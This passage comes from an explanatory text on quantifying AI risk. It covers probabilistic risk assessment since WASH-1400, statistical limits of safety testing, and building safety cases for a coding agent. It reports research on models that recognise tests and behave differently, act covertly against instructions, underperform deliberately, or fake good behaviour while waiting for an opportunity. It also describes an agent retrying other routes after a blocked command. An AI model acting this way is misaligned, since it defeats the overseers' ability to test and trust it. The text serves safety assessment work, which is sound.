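In the version with independent barriers, each of the three probabilities might have a 90 per cent range from a third of its estimate to three times its estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result has a 90 per cent range from about 0.0007 to 0.03 losses a year, a factor of $3^{\sqrt{3}}$, or 6.7, either way. This factor is less than $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ because an estimate that is too high often offsets one that is too low. But if one optimistic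 engineer supplied all three numbers, the errors might all be in the same direction, and the factor could approach 27. The average of the simulated results is also about 0.01, twice the central estimate, because the high values pull it up.

The analyst then compares the result with a tolerable level. The company's draft claim was a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent loss per year, and the whole range is above that, so the managers would have to improve the barriers or weaken the claim. If they accepted one loss per 100 years, or 0.01 per year, the central estimate of 0.005 would pass, but the estimate of 0.05 with the shared credential would fail.

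A limit can also depend on the size of the accident. In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer drew a curve that gave a maximum frequency for each size of radioactive release. He made the limit stricter for large accidents because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. AEC staff used an informal goal of 1 in a million for a major accident and 1 in 10 million for any single scenario. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such goals without generations of operating experience.

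### The reactor study of 1975

The first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. The US Atomic Energy Commission commissioned it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator that year, published it.

The AEC wanted to respond to its own 1957 study, which had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. Attempts in the 1960s to show how unlikely this was had failed. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. When the AEC approached Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a new study, its adviser Stephen Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

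Rasmussen's team of about 60 people worked for three years. US commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the team couldn't estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. They used event trees to trace thousands of possible accidents. For each safety system in those accidents, they used fault trees to calculate a failure rate from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human mistakes. To estimate deaths, they modeled 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

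| Event | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |

The first figure surprised the team, who had expected something close to 1 in a million. They also hadn't expected the main contributors to be small leaks, human error and common causes rather than the huge pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on.

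The executive summary was more comforting, stating that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. It put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of 5 either way. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error ranges were "greatly understated" because the data were often inadequate, the study team couldn't quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right, but nobody could measure whether they were.

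In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, though it supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents, but could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a decision. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, thought the review judged the study's numbers too harshly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the numbers understated the risk by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and probably overstated it.

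Two months after the NRC's statement, operators at Three Mile Island misread a small loss of coolant, and a reactor partly melted down. Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident, and this restored the study's reputation. PRA survived because its account of what could go wrong proved useful even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable, and it now plays a major role in how the NRC regulates reactors.

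### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Rasmussen's team could calculate the failure rate of a cooling system they had never seen fail, because they had data on its pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, note that researchers can't break modern AI into such parts, and that an AI system may fail in new ways. They therefore ask only for broad bands of likelihood and concentrate on finding a wide range of scenarios.

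Their procedure is a workbook that assessors fill in as follows:

1. Choose one aspect of the system from a list. The list covers its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society that it could affect.
2. Hold the other aspects fixed and ask what harm becomes possible if this one reaches its highest plausible level. Consider harm from doing a task well and harm from doing it badly.
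3. Write out each scenario as a chain of steps, working forwards from the AI system or backwards from the harm.
4. Place the harm on a scale of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
5. Place the likelihood in one of nine bands. The highest runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the lowest is beyond 1 in a trillion.
6. Record the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong.

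For the likelihood, assessors estimate each step given the previous ones. A simple chain for misuse would be

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

Test results can inform the probability estimates for individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor might use this as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to evade the filter, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

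The workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. It produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of aspects, a matrix that counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. When team members disagree, they compare their assumptions and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.

Using the maximum stops many harmless scenarios from diluting one serious one. But a system with one scenario at level 6 then gets the same headline score as a system with fifty, and the difference shows only in the matrix. Keeping the highest estimates makes sense for a warning system, but it makes the result a cautious judgement rather than a best estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the workbook as an early version in initial user testing, so there is little evidence yet about whether different teams would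 reach similar levels for the same system.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark score as an input to a risk model rather than a measure of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the AI, against whom, and what obstacles they face.

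The research organisation SaferAI has tried to supply the missing steps for cyber attacks. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), divides one attack on a large company into six components, from the existence of an attacker to the economic damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extend this to nine scenarios, which range from amateur fraud to espionage by states. Each uses the same basic formula:

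$$\text{damage per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the model multiplies together each step's probability of success, given that the step before succeeded. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from about 3 to 8 per cent.

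Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without useful AI, from historical data and expert review. No data link a benchmark score to success in a real attack, so they used expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists. They took two benchmarks, one of security puzzles and one of real software vulnerabilities, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. They then asked the experts, in effect, what the probability of a given step in an attack would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given one in the ranking.

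Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each person, because it had ten factors and five levels of difficulty. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part.

Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used one with a lower end $a$, a peak $m$ and an upper end $b$, whose mean is

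$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

For example, if the range is 100 to 900 attackers with a peak at 200, the mean is 300. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the factors. Each run took all its values from a single expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together. This avoids the false cancellation of errors in the earlier example.

The human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For all nine, Murray and colleagues also collected estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different security specialists. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the answers compare as follows:

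| | Model's estimates compared with the human experts' |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of individual steps | within 6 per cent on average, never more than 15 per cent apart |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | often lower, by up to 70 per cent |
| Increase in total risk | lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |

The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities and about AI more capable than any they had seen. A few answers suggest the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

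In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, but this doesn't show that AI makes those attacks less dangerous. The model's output suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its mean, even if the best guess stays the same.

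Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The estimates for eight scenarios rely on a language model whose answers differed greatly from people's in the only scenario where the two could be compared. Also, once models can solve every benchmark task, the scores will no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Unlike a benchmark score alone, the approach does show which factors matter and where experts disagree.

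### Objections

The lack of an accident record is a problem. WASH-1400 shows that engineers can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, but they need data about its parts. The company can get some of this data by testing its backups and counting how often staff approve harmful requests. But how often the agent attempts something destructive depends on the model, and testing can establish that a rate is very low only with an enormous number of trials.

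An analysis can also miss scenarios. Garrick, who helped define the method, considers this the most important criticism of it. The NRC admitted in 1975 that it couldn't prove its list was complete, but argued that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, which narrowed the search. General-purpose AI has no similar condition that every serious accident must involve. Wisakanto and colleagues use their list of aspects to search more widely. They recommend leaving a generous margin for what the search misses, but their method can't show how large that margin should be.

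Attackers cause a different difficulty because, unlike a faulty valve in a reactor, they adapt. A criminal looks for the weakest part of a network, and an AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. If the company's agent responds to a blocked command by trying four other routes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, its chance of getting through rises from 1 in 100 to about 5 in 100. An analyst can include this behaviour once someone has thought of it. Murray and colleagues accept that their models will need constant revision as attackers change tactics. They also left out new defences and assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities, and both choices raise the estimates.

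Touzet and colleagues looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations handle such limits. All five combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees, which are requirements that must hold however unlikely a failure seems. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, with regulators comparing developers' estimates against limits set in advance. They acknowledge that strong guarantees are difficult because current models are opaque. For the software around the model, the company could require that no credential within the agent's reach can delete a backup. It could then verify this and use probabilities for the remaining risks.

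Critics also object that a number looks more certain than it is, as happened in the executive summary of WASH-1400. Wisakanto and colleagues answer this with broad bands and written reasons. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words such as "low" or "plausible". Neither practice makes a poor estimate accurate, but some decisions don't need an accurate one. In the example with the shared credential, protecting the backups with separate credentials cuts the expected losses from 0.05 to 0.005 a year, while retraining the agent to make half as many destructive attempts cuts them only to 0.025. Separate credentials remain the better choice even if the true rate of attempts is a hundred times higher, because both results are proportional to that rate. Whether the company should use the agent at all does depend on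 the rate.

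## Can testing show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

The company can estimate how often its agent attempts something destructive by giving it test tasks and counting failures. This works well if failures are common. If they are rare, the tests will probably produce none, and the company has to work out how much it can conclude from that.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails each task with probability $p$, independently of the other tasks. The probability of $n$ tasks in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean run unlikely, so testers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

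$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ tasks produce no failures, the testers have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For 3,000 tasks, that is 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being that low. A single failure among the $n$ tasks raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

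| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to compare models. A service could pass 3 million tests without a failure and still fail 1,000 times a day.

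*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports no failures in 100,000 runs for some pairs of model and question template when the software took a majority vote of eight answers. "Five nines" means 99.999 per cent success, or 1 failure in 100,000 runs. Even 100,000 clean runs are too few to show this level of reliability, because the rule of three requires 300,000.

The invented company's agent does 10,000 tasks a year. Showing that it attempts something destructive in at most 1 task in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean tasks, or less than four months of normal work. But the company's draft claim is a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent loss per year, which is 1 in 100 million per task. Testing the whole system to that level would take 300 million clean tasks, or 30,000 years of normal work.

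Testing the gate and the backups separately could reduce the number of tests needed. If each passes 3,000 tests, each has a bound of 1 in 1,000. As with the event tree, multiplying these to get 1 in a million is valid only if the two fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't need this assumption. It adds up the tests of all the parts that must fail together, which here gives $3/6{,}000$, or 1 in 2,000, the same as from 6,000 tests of the whole system.

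### How much a clean result changes the odds

Clean results, meaning tests that produce no harmful output, are still good evidence about common failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3. If it is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds.

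Kaur compared eight test suites against these limits and found the suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can replace many ordinary prompts. Suppose a team of skilled testers would draw out the harm from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the calculation requires both success rates. If the team would also succeed against 90 per cent of safe models, its failure would not change the odds. Measuring the two rates would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

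### Why aviation software can't be tested to its target

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it could still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

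In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

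Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real users. They can afford to test a model on three million short answers. But someone has to judge whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program. Testing is also slower for a coding agent, which may work for hours on a single task.

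Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

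Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no previous opinion about a program should conclude from $t_0$ hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failure is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

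A developer's good record with earlier products gives limited assurance about the next one. If all $n$ earlier products met their targets, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one will too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next product misses its target. The formula assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful when each model can do things that its predecessors couldn't.

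### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results, but it normally needs a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new system, and if the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior.

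Conservative Bayesian inference, which developed from work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), works from a partial prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the engineer states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal $\varepsilon$. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

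Suppose the engineer wants to show that the rate is below a limit $p$, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean tests, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates: exactly $\varepsilon$, with probability $\theta$, and just above $p$, with probability $1 - \theta$. The engineer's confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

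For example, the limit might be 1 in a million and the design goal 1 in 100 million. An engineer who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the goal then needs about 3 million tests without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence in the limit. An engineer who starts with 80 per cent confidence needs 1.6 million, and one who starts with 90 per cent needs 750,000.

However, the prior evidence must support a goal stricter than the limit. If it shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, the least favourable prior puts the rate just above the limit of 1 in a million, and no number of failure-free tests can show that the system meets the limit.

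Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior evidence for a self-driving car could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. The company's approval gate is a similar component. A general-purpose model contains no such component, so the prior for the model alone would rest mostly on judgement.

The method can also mislead people who use it carelessly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that its conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because a prior that is cautious for one claim can be optimistic for another. They also cite results showing that slight dependence between tests can change the answer significantly.

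### Forecasting failures that the tests didn't produce

Two tests may both produce a harmless answer, even though one was much more likely to produce a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate, for each query, the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. They can calculate it from the model's token probabilities if they are looking for one specific answer, or sample many answers to the same query and count how many show the behaviour.

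Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and larger numbers of queries contain more extreme ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by about the same factor. With invented numbers, and a factor of two thirds, the forecast works like this:

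| Number of queries, $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A test of one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no failures here. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about once in every 60 attempts.

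The actual method fits its line to the ten highest values in the test set. Jones and colleagues tried it on Claude models with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries varied the instructions given by a company deploying the model.

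A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a failure is likely, but it is too imprecise to show that a system meets a strict limit, especially since about a third of the forecasts of the worst query were too low. The forecasts extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to measure.

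Other researchers try to estimate one very small probability directly. In 2024, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced four methods, of two kinds:

- Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for this. If an input is 1,000 times more common than it should be, each occurrence counts as a thousandth.
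- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses the numbers in its final layer to estimate how often the rare output would win.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested these methods on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated the probability as zero. The best extrapolation method avoided this but tended to overestimate the probability.

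Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into stages. If an event needs six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, its probability is one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure. Their method was less biased overall, but the older method could still be better for someone who considers underestimates much worse than overestimates. All of this work used transformers with one to four layers, and the rare event was a single token. An agent needs many tokens and several commands to delete a database, and people can phrase it in countless ways.

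### Differences between the tests and real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that nobody could predict its reliability in one setting from tests in a different one. A general-purpose model has more varied uses than any operating system, and people keep finding new ones.

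If tests leave out even a small part of real use, the true failure rate can be much higher than they suggest. Suppose the company runs 3 million tests without a failure, but the tests leave out one kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of real use. If the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 of those requests, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times the bound of 1 in a million that the tests seemed to establish.

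Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so random testing can miss the ones they use. If one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal something dangerous, 3 million random prompts have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a prompt. An attacker who finds one can use it every time and share it with others. Kaur therefore argues that a harm rate depends on the model, how it is questioned and how its answers are scored. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't cover attackers who adjust their prompts to the model's replies.

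Developers also update their models. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the program less reliable by any amount. A developer can repeat automated tests on every version, but months of safe use of the old version count as evidence that the new one is safe only if there is a reason to think the new one is at least as safe as the old. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to take such reasons into account.

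Another option is to release a system in stages, expanding its use only as its record of safe operation grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars. It also shows that a record that counts a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

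Failures are also unlikely to be independent. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that causes one copy to fail will probably cause others to fail too. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million could mean 1,000 failures every day, or no failures for years until a change to a popular database program causes millions in a week. The average is the same, but the second case could be a catastrophe, and tests from before the change wouldn't reveal it. Test results can be correlated too, so 3 million variations on 300 test questions may provide much less evidence than 3 million independent tests.

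Using separately built systems to check each other reduces risk less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for all developers to handle correctly, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A company that asks a second language model to review its agent's commands should expect some of the same overlap in failures.

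### Models that recognise tests

Unlike flight software, a language model can often detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Developers have since released stronger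 models.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from any one developer's traffic.

Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness and changed how the models behaved on safety tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to act covertly against instructions. The training reduced such behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

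A model that recognises tests could weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose, as a simple worst case, that it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10 per cent provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so 3 million clean tests support a bound of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it recognises every test, the results support no bound, however many tests the developer runs. The model may behave just as well in real use, but clean results alone can't establish that.

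Developers can look for signs of the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives similar rates for the model Beam, except in one test of resistance to attacks. This is mildly reassuring, but as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, yet don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

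Tests can also understate what a model can do, which matters when a developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm. Li and colleagues found that choosing questions to suit each model raised some scores by up to 0.08 compared with an earlier study, which had put the same five questions to every model. A low score on a test of dangerous skills may likewise result from poor instructions, missing tools or a model that deliberately underperforms.

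More realistic tests should help. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's staff working with a coding agent to find out whether the task or the setting makes a test recognisable. The invented company could make the setting more realistic by running its agent on a full copy of the database, with real requests from staff. The task is harder to disguise. As the institute points out, many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

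## How is a safety case for an AI model built?

The invented company now has a theorem about its approval gate, an estimate of how often it will lose data, and test results for its agent. In a safety case, the company explains how these combine and whether they are enough.

### Parts and notations

People usually draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim goes at the top, along with its context, such as which version of the agent it covers, what access the agent has and for how long. An argument breaks this claim into narrower and narrower subclaims, until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

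Two notations are common for writing safety cases. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named after its three main symbols. The equivalent symbols in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) are goals, strategies and solutions, and GSN adds symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE because its diagrams are easier for newcomers to read.

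Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use three types of argument:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. "The agent won't destroy data" might become one claim for each way of destroying data. This needs a side-claim that the list is complete.
- Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. "The agent rarely attempts anything destructive at work" might become "it rarely does so in tests". The side-claim is that the tests resemble the work.
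- Evidence incorporation explains why a piece of evidence is enough to support a claim.

Many weak points in a safety case are in the side-claims. The author should answer every defeater (a reason for doubt) or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

### A tree for the coding agent

Suppose the company's managers accept one permanent loss of customer records per 100 years, or 0.01 a year, and have moved the backups to separate credentials. Their safety case might look like this:

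- **Top claim:** this version of the agent, with this access, is safe enough to work on this database for the next twelve months.
  - The expected number of permanent losses is at most 0.01 a year. *Evidence: the event tree.* Its inputs are five further claims:
    - The agent attempts something destructive in at most 1 task in 1,000. *Evidence: 3,000 test tasks without a failure.*
    - No deletion gets through the gate without its own approval. *Evidence: the theorem, and a proof that the gate's code follows the two rules.*
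    - Staff approve at most 5 in 1,000 harmful requests. *Evidence: drills with planted requests.*
    - The agent gets around the gate in at most 4.5 of 1,000 attempts. *Evidence: searches for stray credentials, and attacks by testers.*
    - The backups fail at most 1 time in 20, even when the gate has failed. *Evidence: practice restores, and a check that the agent can't reach the backups.*
  - Side-claim: these routes cover every way in which the agent could destroy data.
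  - Side-claim: the model, the gate and the agent's access will stay the same for twelve months.

The theorem supports one claim near the bottom of the safety case. It rules out faults in the gate's code, which reduces the estimated loss rate only from 0.005 to 0.00475 a year. The estimated loss rate is evidence for the claim just below the top.

Neither the theorem nor the estimate supports the side-claims. The theorem does not cover overwriting every email address with a blank, and the event tree has no branch for it. The managers also have to justify the limit of 0.01, because calculation alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

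The company may be unable to guarantee the side-claim that the model will stay the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026) point out that many applications depend on models that another firm maintains and can change without notice.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar example, in which a fictional company wants to use a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently supply one. Without it, a company has to rely on its own tests to support any claim about how the model behaves.

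### Four families of argument

Most of the company's case concerns the software around the model. A developer that offers a model to millions of people also has to argue about the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four families:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
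- **Control:** safeguards around the system, such as monitoring and containment, prevent it from causing a catastrophe.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these families in this order as AI becomes more powerful. The company can't use an inability argument even now, because any agent that can write useful database commands can also write one that deletes a table.

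For a trustworthiness argument, a developer must show that the system behaved well in a wide range of reliable tests and will continue to do so in use. This involves the same difficulties that limit testing in general, and Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways around them. A developer could argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were faking good behaviour while waiting for an opportunity, and then show that it isn't faking. Alternatively, the developer could find out what the system internally represents about whether its actions are safe. Clymer and colleagues expect both approaches to require fundamental research advances.

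A deference argument requires AI advisers that can make good judgements and do so consistently. Showing that they consistently make good judgements requires a trustworthiness argument, so deference moves the problem to another AI system. That might still help if the adviser is easier to test than the system it judges.

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three.

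They also describe how to combine such arguments into a complete case. The developer defines the whole system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies any assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into parts, argues that no part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and finally argues that the parts couldn't cause one together. The last step matters because a model and the program that checks its output might each pass their tests and still fail in combination.

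### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. The argument runs from the top claim down to test results:

1. **Acceptable risk.** The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't set a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one.
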